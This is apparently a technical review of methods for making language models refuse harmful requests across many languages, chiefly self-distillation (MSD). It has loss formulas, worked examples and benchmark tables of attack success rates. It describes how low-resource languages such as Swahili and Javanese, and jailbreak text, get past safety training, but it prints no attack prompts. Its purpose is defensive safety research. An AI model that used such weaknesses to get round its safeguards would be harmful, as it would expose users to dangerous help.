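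The published results for the filtered students don't include invalid answers either. In three of the earlier runs, Llama's unsafe rate dipped while its share of safe answers also fell, so some of the improvement to 5.9% could come from more invalid answers. The tests also included no harmless requests with alarming wording, so a student that refused almost anything sensitive would have scored very well.

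Zhang and colleagues propose two further causes, which they didn't test directly. One is that distillation amplifies the teacher's faults, so that o1-mini's unsafe rate of 3.1% rises in the student. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't trace a student's failures to particular failures of the teacher. The simplest test would be to remove only the unsafe answers from the training set and leave the boundary answers in.

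The other proposed cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model learned earlier. The lower maths scores suggest that the students lost some of what they had learned. But after filtering, the unsafe rates fell sharply while the maths scores barely recovered, so whatever damaged the maths was not enough to keep Llama and Qwen unsafe. Developers who fix the safety problem by filtering shouldn't expect the maths scores to recover too.

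### Would copying probabilities have been worse?

Zhang and colleagues had expected the teacher's token probabilities to work better than its text, because the probabilities carry more information. They cite an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, *To Distill or Not to Distill: Knowledge Transfer Undermines Safety of LLMs*, that found the opposite. By their account, it found that both kinds of distillation can make models less safe, and that the loss of safety was about 50% greater with probabilities than with text. The submission attributes this to students becoming less certain about individual tokens in safety tests and to odd shifts in the meaning of their answers.

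MSD also copies probabilities, but this is less worrying there because the setting is different. Ordinary distillation pulls the student towards a different model in everything it writes, including text unrelated to safety. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra context, so the student initially has nothing to learn wherever that context leaves the prediction unchanged. MSD's context should mostly change predictions that bear on whether to refuse, since that is the subject of the instruction.

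*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows how ordinary distillation can weaken refusals. The researchers trained small models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. They compared fine-tuning on the reference answers with training that gave equal weight to those answers and to the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks.

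| Student | Benchmark | Before | Answers only | Answers and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18 | 22.50 | 39.75 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 28.71 | 30.86 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56 | 13.25 | 19.56 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 53.18 | 51.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69 | 31.94 | 30.81 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 41.67 | 40.99 |

Adding the probabilities made Llama do much worse on HarmBench and made little difference in several other cases. Even training on the harmless answers alone made every student less safe on both benchmarks. The training data contained no harmful requests, so nothing in it reinforced refusal.

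The damage also depended on whether training used the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. These figures come from training with the markers. Without them, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench after distillation was 19.18% instead of 51.36%, although the tests always used the markers. Budathoki and colleagues found that students trained without markers also gained less in general ability. A developer who wants a model to learn refusals should probably keep the markers, because the refusals have to carry over to real chats.

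Copying another model's probabilities can make a student safer when the queries are harmful. When Qin and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as an on-policy teacher for Qwen3-8B on XSafety, the student's ASR on MultiJail fell from 21.68% to 12.07%. MSD's self-teacher did somewhat better, at 10.04%. So the larger losses in *To Distill or Not to Distill* are a reason to test any distilled model carefully, but not strong evidence against MSD.

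### How to filter written refusals

Filtering can improve the answers, but the student still trains only on text it didn't write, which may make its safety less durable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred safety from one 1.7B model to another of the same size. The off-policy student began with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.31%, about as good as the on-policy student's. After further fine-tuning it rose to 15.47%, higher than that of a model with ordinary safety training. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model has good reason to prefer on-policy training.

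Training on the teacher's written answers still makes sense when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, or when the student writes the target language too badly to learn from its own attempts. None of the studies above tested a complete filtering procedure, so the following rules combine their methods with inferences from their failures.

1. Tell the teacher what to do. Ask it to refuse harmful requests briefly, to answer harmless ones, and to write in the language of the query. This should leave fewer boundary answers to remove.
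2. Remove unsafe answers before anything else. For the self-written refusals in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, did this job. Such classifiers can also be weak in low-resource languages, so a fluent speaker should check a sample, including some of the answers that passed.
3. Remove answers that are garbled, irrelevant or in the wrong language. For translated answers, set a minimum quality score, as SDRRL does, and read some of the text on both sides of the cut-off.
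4. Judge boundary answers together with their queries. If the query asks for help with harm, replace a long discussion with a direct refusal. If it comes from someone in distress or asks a legitimate question about history, a fuller answer may be right, and removing every such answer would teach over-refusal.
5. Count what remains in each language and for each type of harm. A filter that removes 43% of the answers overall could remove nearly all of them in one category, and the student would then learn little about it.
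6. Train one student on the filtered answers and another on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered ones, with several seeds each. Count unsafe and invalid answers separately, and test harmless requests and maths as well. If the filtered student is no better than the other, the filter is removing the wrong answers.

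## Training on the teacher's token probabilities

MSD trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The student therefore also learns which words the teacher is unlikely to output, whereas a written answer shows only the words it did output.

### One training step

Qin and colleagues train on a query as follows:

1. Take the query in one of the training languages, together with its English version.
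2. Sample an answer of L tokens, from the student in on-policy training or from the teacher in off-policy training.
3. Run both models over that same answer. At each position t, record the student's next-token probabilities π_t, given the target-language query and the answer so far. Record the teacher's probabilities q_t, given the same text plus its extra context.
4. Compute the reverse KL divergence at each position and average it over the answer.
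5. Change the student's weights slightly to lower this average, and leave the teacher's weights as they are.

In symbols, with a for a token in the vocabulary:

D_t = Σ π_t(a) · log( π_t(a) / q_t(a) ), summed over all tokens a

loss = (1/L) · Σ D_t, summed over all positions t

In the earlier Swahili example about starting someone else's car, the student was more likely to open with "Kwanza" ("first") and the teacher with "Samahani" ("sorry"). With the probabilities given there, and all other words counted as one token, D is about 1.77 at that position. Training lowers D by moving the student's probability from "Kwanza" to "Samahani".

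Dividing by L keeps a long answer from counting more than a short one. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu and colleagues sum the divergences without dividing, so longer answers have more influence. They also reduce computation by using only the student's 256 most likely tokens. Their teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's, with α = 0.01. Their general safety training lasts only 50 steps, which leaves a moving teacher little time to go wrong. After those steps, the original model's weights still count for about 61% of the teacher's.

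### Text from the student or from the teacher

Off-policy MSD uses the teacher's answers, but it differs from fine-tuning on them because the student has to match all of the teacher's probabilities at each token. It is also more convenient than on-policy training, which needs new answers throughout because the student's answers change as it learns. The teacher never changes, so a developer can generate all of its answers once before training starts.

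The table shows the average ASR over ten languages for the complete method, including the token weights described later.

| Model | MultiJail, off-policy | MultiJail, on-policy | PKU-SafeRLHF, off-policy | PKU-SafeRLHF, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.41% | 5.94% | 10.98% | 6.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.90% | 10.04% | 6.54% | 7.62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.86% | 2.48% | 9.96% | 3.90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.92% | 2.03% | 1.22% | 1.78% |

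On-policy training was much better than off-policy training for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, but the choice made little difference for Qwen3 and Llama 3. For those two models, which method did better on PKU-SafeRLHF depends on the judge. Off-policy training did better for both under GPT-4o's labels, but on-policy training did better for Qwen3 under GPT-5.5's labels and for Llama 3 under those of a third judge, GLM-5.2.

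On-policy training also preserved general ability better than off-policy training in three of the four models. Qwen2.5's MGSM maths score stayed at 63.89 with on-policy training but fell to 60.44 with off-policy training. Llama 3's score rose from 56.04 to 58.11 with on-policy training and barely changed, at 55.89, with off-policy training. The exception was Qwen3, whose score rose from 64.87 to 74.04 with on-policy training and to 75.53 with off-policy training.

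*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* also supports training on the student's own text. Across five reasoning models, on-policy self-distillation balanced safety and reasoning better than fine-tuning on refusals the model had written under a safety prompt, with the largest gains in small models. But the two methods also differ in their training signal, since self-distillation uses probabilities and fine-tuning uses only text. The MSD comparison is cleaner because both versions use probabilities and differ only in who writes the answer.

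On-policy training therefore seems the better default for a student that can write the target language. If the student's answers are mostly garbled, the teacher's text is more useful to train on, provided the extra context helps the teacher write the language better.

### Why reverse KL suits refusals

Wu and colleagues argue for reverse KL because a student needs only one of the many acceptable ways to refuse. Safety training doesn't have to reproduce every answer the teacher might give, but it must stop the student from putting probability on answers the teacher would avoid. *SafeSteer* also uses reverse KL, because it pushes a model towards a single, explicit kind of refusal.

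An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The teacher is about equally likely to open a refusal with "Samahani" or "Siwezi" ("I can't"), and hardly ever opens with "Kwanza". Student A strongly prefers one refusal. Student B uses both refusals but begins a harmful answer one time in five. The last three columns give each student's distance from the teacher. One of these measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two models' KL divergences from their average, m = ½(q + π).

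| | Samahani | Siwezi | Kwanza | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | | |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.377 | 0.536 | 0.105 |
| Student B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.058 |

Student A is closer to the teacher only under reverse KL. Forward KL penalises A heavily for giving too little probability to "Siwezi" ("I can't"), although a user who gets "Samahani" ("Sorry") every time is no less safe.

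Qin and colleagues compared the three divergences in on-policy training. The table gives the average ASR.

| Divergence | Qwen3-8B: MultiJail | Qwen3-8B: PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B: MultiJail | Llama 3 8B: PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.79% | 9.53% | 2.67% | 3.84% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 10.85% | 8.02% | 2.38% | 2.62% |
| Reverse KL | 10.04% | 7.62% | 2.03% | 1.78% |

Reverse KL did best in every column. It led forward KL by about two points or more in three columns, but led Jensen–Shannon by less than one point in all of them.

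Other work on safety has made different choices. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, and *EOPSA* uses forward KL. One argument for forward KL comes from how strongly each divergence changes the student. A model gives every token a raw score, which it converts into a probability. The gradient for a token's score, which determines how hard training pushes that score up or down, is

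reverse KL: π(a) · [ log( π(a) / q(a) ) − D ]

forward KL: π(a) − q(a)

Suppose the student gives a refusal a probability of 0.001 and a harmful opening 0.999, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The upward push on the refusal's score is then about 0.009 with reverse KL and 0.9 with forward KL, which is about a hundred times stronger. Reverse KL multiplies the push on each score by the student's probability for that option, so a student that is almost certain to comply learns very little from reverse KL at that position. A mix of the two would be worth trying for a language in which the model hardly ever refuses.

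Reverse KL may have other drawbacks. According to *SafeSteer*, computing it over the whole vocabulary also changes tokens that matter for general ability, so its method limits the loss to a small set of safety tokens. The on-policy results above suggest that MSD mostly avoids this damage without such a limit. A student that settles on one kind of refusal might also give everyone similar replies, which would be a poor way to answer the XSafety queries from people in distress.

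### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

The loss above weights all positions equally. If a refusal has one decisive word and forty routine ones, small differences between the teacher and student on the routine words can add up to more than the difference on the decisive word. Dual-Perspective Safety Weighting (DPSW) gives each position a weight based on how confident the teacher's prediction is and how far the student's prediction is from it.

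The teacher's part uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. Take the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, writing q̄ for the results. Then

w_T = 1 − [ − Σ q̄(a) · log q̄(a) ] / log K

The weight is 1 if the teacher is certain of one token and 0 if it gives all K tokens equal probability. Restricting the sum to K tokens keeps thousands of very unlikely ones from affecting the result. Qin and colleagues base this part on *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that models refuse with high confidence but are much less certain when they write something dangerous.

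For the student's part, let a* be the teacher's most likely token:

w_S = 1 − π(a*)

The student's disagreement is high when it gives little probability to the word the teacher would choose. This is multiplied by the teacher's certainty because neither measure would work well alone. The teacher is often nearly certain about the second half of a long word, but so is the student, so there is nothing to correct. The student may also disagree with the teacher about an adjective that the teacher is itself unsure about.

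The last step rescales the products so that the weights in each answer average 1:

w_t = w_T · w_S

w̃_t = L · w_t / Σ w_t

loss = (1/L) · Σ w̃_t · D_t

Training treats the weights as constants because the student could otherwise lower its loss by changing them instead of its answers. Computing the weights adds at most 45 seconds to an epoch that takes hours.

### A worked example with two tokens

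Suppose an answer has two positions, each with two possible tokens, so K = 2. At the refusal position, one token begins a refusal and the other begins a harmful answer. At the filler position, both tokens are harmless words. The probabilities are invented.

| | Refusal position | Filler position |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Student | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Reverse KL, D | 0.751 | 0.020 |
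| Teacher's part, w_T | 0.531 | 0.029 |
| Student's part, w_S | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Raw weight, w | 0.319 | 0.0145 |
| Normalised weight, w̃ | 1.91 | 0.09 |

Without weights, the mean loss is (0.751 + 0.020)/2, or 0.386. With weights, it is (1.91 × 0.751 + 0.09 × 0.020)/2, or about 0.719. The weights average 1, but the loss almost doubles because the larger weight multiplies the larger divergence.

The refusal position already supplied 97% of the loss before weighting, so weighting can add little for an answer this short. If the answer had 40 such filler tokens alongside the same refusal token, the refusal token would supply 48% of the loss without weighting and 95% with it.

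With K = 32, the value used in the main experiments, the effect would be much milder. The filler's entropy is divided by log 32 instead of log 2, so the teacher's part of its weight rises from 0.029 to 0.81, assuming the other 30 tokens have zero probability. The normalised weights in the two-token answer become 1.15 and 0.85, and the refusal's share among 40 fillers reaches only 55%. A larger K makes the teacher look confident almost everywhere, except where it spreads its probability over many words.

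### Do the weights find the right tokens?

To check this, Qin and colleagues sampled 1,000 XSafety questions and recorded the weights on the students' answers at the first training step. GPT-4o divided each answer into safety-critical and non-critical stretches without access to these weights. A stretch was critical if it helped to judge the harm, refuse, set a limit or direct the user somewhere safer.

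| Model | Type of token | Average w | Average w_T | Average w_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Safety-critical | 0.189 | 0.886 | 0.253 |
| | Non-critical | 0.112 | 0.740 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety-critical | 0.182 | 0.852 | 0.281 |
| | Non-critical | 0.117 | 0.709 | 0.235 |

Safety-critical tokens got 1.6 to 1.7 times as much weight as the others, a much smaller difference than the 22-fold one in the K = 2 example.

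The labels may hide part of the effect. Under GPT-4o's instructions, an opening like "Sure, here is how" would probably count as non-critical because it doesn't support a refusal. But the student most needs correcting there, and DPSW should assign those tokens a high weight. A better check would label the positions where a judge thinks the answer should have turned towards refusal.

DPSW also doesn't distinguish disagreements about safety from disagreements about style. If the English context makes the teacher confident in a more formal greeting, the greeting gets a high weight. In *EOPSA*, about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, and just over half of that came from tokens unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* addresses this with a word list for each family of models. An AI judge compares the student's first-choice word with the teacher's and keeps the pairs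 that mark a turn to refusal (such as "The" to "But"), a check for risk, or a mention of harm. Training then uses only about 2% of the tokens. This list would have to be rebuilt for Swahili or Bengali, whereas DPSW works in any language without one.

### What the weights gain

The next table shows how many points DPSW took off the average ASR, compared with the same training without weights.

| Model | MultiJail, off-policy | MultiJail, on-policy | PKU-SafeRLHF, off-policy | PKU-SafeRLHF, on-policy |
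|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.35 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.09 | 2.51 | 1.52 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.63 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.24 |

DPSW adds gains of 0.4 to 2.9 points, and most of MSD's improvement comes from the rest of the method. On MultiJail, unweighted on-policy training lowered Llama 3's score from 21.21% to 3.33%, and DPSW lowered it further to 2.03%.

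Qin and colleagues also varied K. On Qwen3-8B, they replaced DPSW with two existing methods that adapt the loss token by token. *AdaKD* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a general method for distilling language models, and *ToDi* (Jung and colleagues, 2025) controls the divergence separately at each token. All of these runs were on-policy and used the same teacher context.

| Weighting | Qwen3-8B: MultiJail | Qwen3-8B: PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B: MultiJail | Llama 3 8B: PKU-SafeRLHF |
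|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.09% | 9.10% | 3.33% | 3.02% |
| DPSW, K = 16 | 10.69% | 8.24% | 2.60% | 2.16% |
| DPSW, K = 32 | 10.04% | 7.62% | 2.03% | 1.78% |
| DPSW, K = 64 | 10.49% | 7.23% | 2.28% | 1.88% |
| AdaKD | 12.18% | 9.06% | – | – |
| ToDi | 10.87% | 8.36% | – | – |

AdaKD did worse than no weighting on MultiJail and about the same on PKU-SafeRLHF, so adaptive weights don't always help. ToDi helped slightly, and DPSW did better than both.

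### Are these gaps larger than chance?

Qin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their results don't show how much the numbers would change with a different random seed. The error from the limited number of test queries can be estimated. MultiJail has 3,150 queries across the ten languages. If these were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.5 points for a gap between two rates near 10%, and about 0.8 points for a gap between rates of 2% and 3%.

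By that standard, the on-policy gain of 2.51 points for Llama 2 is clearly larger than chance, but the gains of 0.44 for Qwen2.5 and 1.05 for Qwen3 are not. The estimate is crude because translations of one query tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the true margin of error, while both versions of a model answer the same queries, which narrows it.

Differences between training runs add to this and can be just as large. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 four times on o1-mini's answers, the resulting models' unsafe rates ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%.

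The consistency of the results is better evidence for weighting than any single gap. The comparison covers eight pairs of training runs (four models, each trained on-policy and off-policy), and the weighted run did better on both benchmarks in every pair. If the weights had no effect and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 256. The weighted runs had an advantage because the published search over K uses the test benchmarks, but even the worst K scored 0.40 to 0.86 points higher than no weighting.

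DPSW probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The gaps between K = 32 and K = 64 and between DPSW and ToDi are below one point, too small to justify preferring K = 32 or to be sure that DPSW beats ToDi. Reverse KL's lead over forward KL is more convincing, but its lead over Jensen–Shannon is mostly within the margin. Six one-epoch runs of Qwen3-8B, three with weights and three without, would take only about 18 GPU-hours and give a much better estimate of the gain from DPSW.

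### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

On-policy training relies on the teacher to correct answers that have already gone wrong, and the teacher can't always do this. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in multilingual maths and called it teacher drift. In one example, a student working in Korean keeps stating that a dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher, which has the correct solution in its context, predicts "12" the first two times, but by token 314 it predicts "10" as well.

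They tracked drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the words the student had actually written. With y_s for the token at position s:

C_t = exp( average of log( q_s(y_s) / π_s(y_s) ) over all positions s before t )

When C is 0.5, the teacher typically gives the student's words half the probability that the student does, and the two probabilities are about equal when C is close to 1. C rose towards 1 as answers got longer, and it rose earlier in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in languages with more text.

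A high C could also mean that the student has made no mistakes, so Cho and colleagues ran a second test. They took problems that the teacher could solve from scratch but the student got wrong, and had the teacher continue from longer and longer pieces of the student's failed attempt. The teacher reached the right answer less often as the pieces got longer.

The difference between languages is less certain for models of the size used in MSD. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher began to drift, by the study's criterion, about 4% of the way through an answer in low-resource languages and 13% in high-resource ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, drift began slightly earlier in high-resource languages (5.0%) than in low-resource ones (6.4%).

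The teacher can still be useful after a mistake. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher given the solution rescued 77% of failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student alone. The teacher was less certain on failed attempts, with an average entropy of 0.461 compared with 0.297 on correct ones, so DPSW would tend to give less weight to text that follows a mistake. This helps if the teacher has started to drift, but it weakens the correction if the teacher is right but uncertain.

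Drift can go unnoticed because the training loss still falls. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a capable student only on problems it was failing. The divergence between student and teacher shrank, but accuracy on new problems got worse. Divergence is low when the student has stopped making a mistake, but also when the teacher's predictions match the mistake.

In MSD, training reduced the divergence between student and teacher by 34% for Llama 3 and 39% for Qwen3 in the training languages, and by 30% and 33% in languages absent from training. As Qin and colleagues note, this closeness doesn't establish safety on its own. The lower ASR is stronger evidence. About two thirds of the divergence remained in students that were nearly as safe as their teachers, or safer in Llama 3's case, so much of it probably had little to do with safety.

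### Drift in safety training

A model can stop and refuse at any point in a harmful answer, without having to find and repair an earlier step as it would in a maths problem. Even so, the teachers in *EOPSA* also failed more often on longer unsafe answers. *EOPSA* measured this by the teacher rescue rate, the share of the student's unfinished answers that the teacher could bring to a safe end.

Answers can also be cut too short. In the reverse test, the student continued safe answers that the teacher had begun, and it was more likely to stay safe when the beginnings were longer. *EOPSA* therefore picks the longest of several lengths at which the rescue rate is still above a chosen threshold. It remeasures the rate during training and allows longer answers as the student becomes safer. This roughly halved the computation used to generate answers.

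Nobody has measured the rescue rate for MSD. Qwen3's answers were over three times as long as Llama 3's, so drift had more tokens over which to develop. Off-policy training, which avoids drift, did slightly better than on-policy training for Qwen3 on both benchmarks, and drift could be part of the reason. But the gaps are small enough to be chance, and Qwen3's weak Swahili affects both results.

### Two remedies from multilingual reasoning

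Cho and colleagues propose to train only on the part of an answer that comes before drift, and only if the teacher can still save it. Their method, TOPSD, works like this:

1. Sample an answer from the student and compute C at every position.
2. Find the first place where C stays above 0.9 for four positions in a row, and discard everything from there on. If there is no such place, keep the whole answer.
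3. Have the teacher continue from the cut and check its final result.
4. If the result is correct, train the student on the part before the cut, using reverse KL. If it is wrong, skip the answer. The teacher's continuation serves only as a test, and the student never trains on it.

The table compares TOPSD with COPSD, Liu and colleagues' method, which uses an English solution and trains on the whole answer. It gives average accuracy in ten languages on PolyMath, a set of maths problems, at the second-hardest of its four levels. The last column covers only Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

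| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.23 | 15.49 | 22.37 | 7.56 |
| COPSD | 9.95 | 16.19 | 22.48 | 5.51 |
| TOPSD | 11.60 | 17.79 | 25.12 | 8.98 |

COPSD made the largest model worse in the low-resource languages, while TOPSD improved it. On Qwen3-1.7B, cutting answers without the final check scored 10.76, and keeping the first 10% of every answer with the check scored 10.69, so both the cutting and the check seem to contribute.

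The method is sensitive to its settings, though. Requiring eight positions in a row instead of four moved the average cut only from 10.5% to 11.6% of the way through the answer, but the score fell from 11.60 to 10.27. Such a small change in the training text shouldn't affect the score that much, so some of TOPSD's lead on this model may be luck.

The other remedy keeps the whole answer but changes what each token is for. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *RP-OPSD*, argue that neither the teacher's confidence nor its raw disagreement with the student is a good guide to the tokens that matter. That is a direct challenge to DPSW, which combines the two. They run the teacher twice instead. Both times it sees the question in the target language and in English, but only once does it see the English solution. Write q⁺ for its probabilities with the solution and q⁻ for those without:

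a_t = Σ q⁺(a) · log( q⁺(a) / q⁻(a) )

If a_t is large, the solution changes what the teacher would write next, so the position probably involves a step of reasoning. If it is small, the position is probably a matter of grammar or wording. The method turns a_t into a number g_t that ranges from a small minimum to 1, and trains with

loss = average of [ g_t · KL(q⁺ ‖ π) + λ · (1 − g_t) · KL(r ‖ π) ]

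Here r is the original model's probability distribution given only the target-language question, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Both terms are forward KL divergences. The student learns from the teacher where the solution matters and stays close to its original way of writing elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues compared this with COPSD, which weights all tokens equally, and with EGRSD, which weights them by the teacher's confidence. Each figure is the percentage of maths problems, written in 12 African languages, that a model solved in at least one of 12 attempts.

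| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.90 | 20.30 |
| Equal weights (COPSD) | 16.70 | 21.63 |
| Teacher's confidence (EGRSD) | 16.40 | 22.68 |
| RP-OPSD | 19.07 | 26.83 |

Weighting tokens by confidence alone was hardly better than weighting them equally. In a separate test in Swahili, the smaller model scored 26.0 when trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest g_t, 20.8 with a random 20%, and 15.6 with the lowest 20%. This is good evidence that the contrast between the teacher's two runs finds useful tokens. DPSW may find them too, since it also takes the student's disagreement into account. The two methods have never been compared directly.

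Both papers tested these remedies on reasoning, mainly in maths, but not on safety. TOPSD's check relies on a known correct answer, and safety has no equivalent, so an AI judge would have to decide whether the teacher's continuation is safe. Such judges can be unreliable in the languages where the most improvement is needed.

RP-OPSD would also need a new contrast. A developer could run MSD's teacher twice with the English query and include the instruction to look for harm in only one of the runs. The positions where the instruction changes the prediction should be the ones relevant to the decision to refuse. But this contrast would miss anything the student could learn from the English query alone, and the English query alone accounts for part of MSD's improvement.

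Before building either method, a developer can find out whether drift is a problem in the target language at all:

1. Collect a few hundred unsafe answers that the untrained student gives in that language.
2. Cut each one after 10, 30, 100 and 300 tokens.
3. Have the teacher, with its full context, continue from each cut, and have a fluent speaker or a tested judge decide whether it turns back to safety.
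4. Do the same in English for comparison.

If the teacher recovers about as often after 300 tokens as after 10, ordinary on-policy training should be fine. If it recovers only from short beginnings, the simplest fix is to limit the length of the student's answers during training. If it can't recover even after ten tokens, on-policy training will help little in that language, and the teacher's own answers are better training text.

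## Judging whether the student became safer

A student's attack success rate (ASR) can fall because the student refuses more harmful requests, writes fewer garbled answers, or starts refusing almost everything. The MSD paper separates harmful answers from garbled ones only for Swahili and doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

### The two sets of harmful queries

MultiJail has prompts covering 18 kinds of harm. Each language has 315 prompts, so one extra failure raises that language's ASR by about 0.32 percentage points.

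Qin and colleagues made their second test from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts that each come with two answers and safety labels for both. They proceeded as follows:

1. Take the collection's test portion, which has 7,495 different prompts.
2. Keep a prompt only if both answers were unsafe, at the second level of severity or above, every time the prompt appeared. This left 2,752 prompts.
3. Draw 500 of these at random and have GPT-4o translate them into the other nine languages.

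This favours prompts that have already drawn harmful answers from other models. But the filter is based on the answers, so a harmless question that got two bad answers could pass. As a check, GPT-5.5 labelled the 500 English prompts on their own and found 481 harmful, 15 ambiguous and 4 benign. The set is clean, but the 19 ambiguous or benign prompts make up 3.8% of it, which is larger than Llama 3's ASR of 1.78% after on-policy training. Differences of a percentage point or two between very safe models could therefore depend on how they handle these prompts.

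Native speakers verified the MultiJail translations, whereas the PKU-SafeRLHF translations came from GPT-4o without this check. If a Javanese translation loses the harmful part of a request, a helpful answer is safe, and the measured ASR is too low. MultiJail is therefore the better evidence for low-resource languages.

Both tests use harmful requests without jailbreak text. The results are weak evidence of how the student would respond to determined attackers, since Deng and colleagues found that a jailbreak could undo most of ChatGPT's safety even in English.

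### MSD against its competitors

The table gives ASR on MultiJail, averaged over ten languages. All the trained models had one epoch on the same XSafety queries, with the same choice of batch sizes and learning rates.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.26% | 21.68% | 22.03% | 21.21% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.59% | 17.08% | 26.03% | 8.48% |
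| DPO | 14.13% | 19.53% | 18.70% | 8.44% |
| SDRRL | 16.25% | 14.16% | 11.18% | 12.61% |
| MPO | 14.86% | 12.44% | 19.68% | 11.84% |
| Best competitor | 12.38% (KTO) | 12.44% (MPO) | 11.18% (SDRRL) | 6.09% (rDPO) |
| MSD, on-policy | 5.94% | 10.04% | 2.48% | 2.03% |

KTO and rDPO are variants of preference tuning. A different competitor came second to MSD for each model, so a developer choosing among them in advance could easily have chosen badly. MSD beat them all on every model, both on-policy and off-policy, and did the same on PKU-SafeRLHF.

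Results differ greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. The MultiJail figures below are for on-policy MSD, and an asterisk marks languages absent from training.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.54% | 0.63% | 13.65% | 0.95% |
| Chinese | 10.79% | 0.95% | 6.35% | 0.32% |
| Italian* | 22.54% | 1.27% | 13.97% | 1.90% |
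| Vietnamese* | 13.65% | 1.59% | 10.48% | 0.95% |
| Arabic | 11.43% | 1.27% | 12.70% | 3.81% |
| Korean* | 17.46% | 1.27% | 13.33% | 2.22% |
| Thai* | 10.79% | 1.90% | 9.52% | 1.90% |
| Bengali | 13.97% | 2.22% | 22.22% | 3.81% |
| Swahili* | 69.52% | 4.13% | 94.92% | 67.62% |
| Javanese* | 39.37% | 5.08% | 19.68% | 16.83% |

Llama 3 improved most in Swahili and Javanese, although its training data had no queries in either language. Across the six unseen languages, its average ASR fell from 28.9% to 2.5%. In Swahili, the next-best method left ASR at 14.29%. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that safety carries over to languages outside the training data.

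Swahili alone accounts for two thirds of Qwen3's remaining average ASR of 10.04%. In the other nine languages, the model's average ASR fell from 13.5% to 3.6%, a large improvement.

The Javanese results are harder to interpret. Qwen3's failures on MultiJail fell from 62 to 53, which could easily be chance, while its ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 18.00% to 3.20%. The two sets contain different harms, which may explain the gap, but GPT-4o's Javanese translations may also be easier for the model than Javanese that native speakers have checked. A developer who ran only the machine-translated test would have concluded that the Javanese problem was solved.

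### Harmful answers and garbled ones

The ASR counts both unsafe answers, which may help someone do harm, and invalid answers, which help nobody, including people with ordinary questions. Qin and colleagues published the separate shares for the two Qwen models in Swahili. In the table below, the safe share is 100% minus the ASR, and the last column gives the percentage of valid answers that were unsafe.

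| Student, MultiJail in Swahili | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Unsafe among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, off-policy | 46.67% | 13.65% | 39.68% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 66.67% | 5.71% | 27.62% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, off-policy | 36.19% | 6.67% | 57.14% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 32.38% | 6.67% | 60.95% | 17.1% |

The off-policy Qwen3 student had an attack success rate of 63.81%, but it gave a harmful answer to only about one query in fifteen, because most of its failures were bad Swahili.

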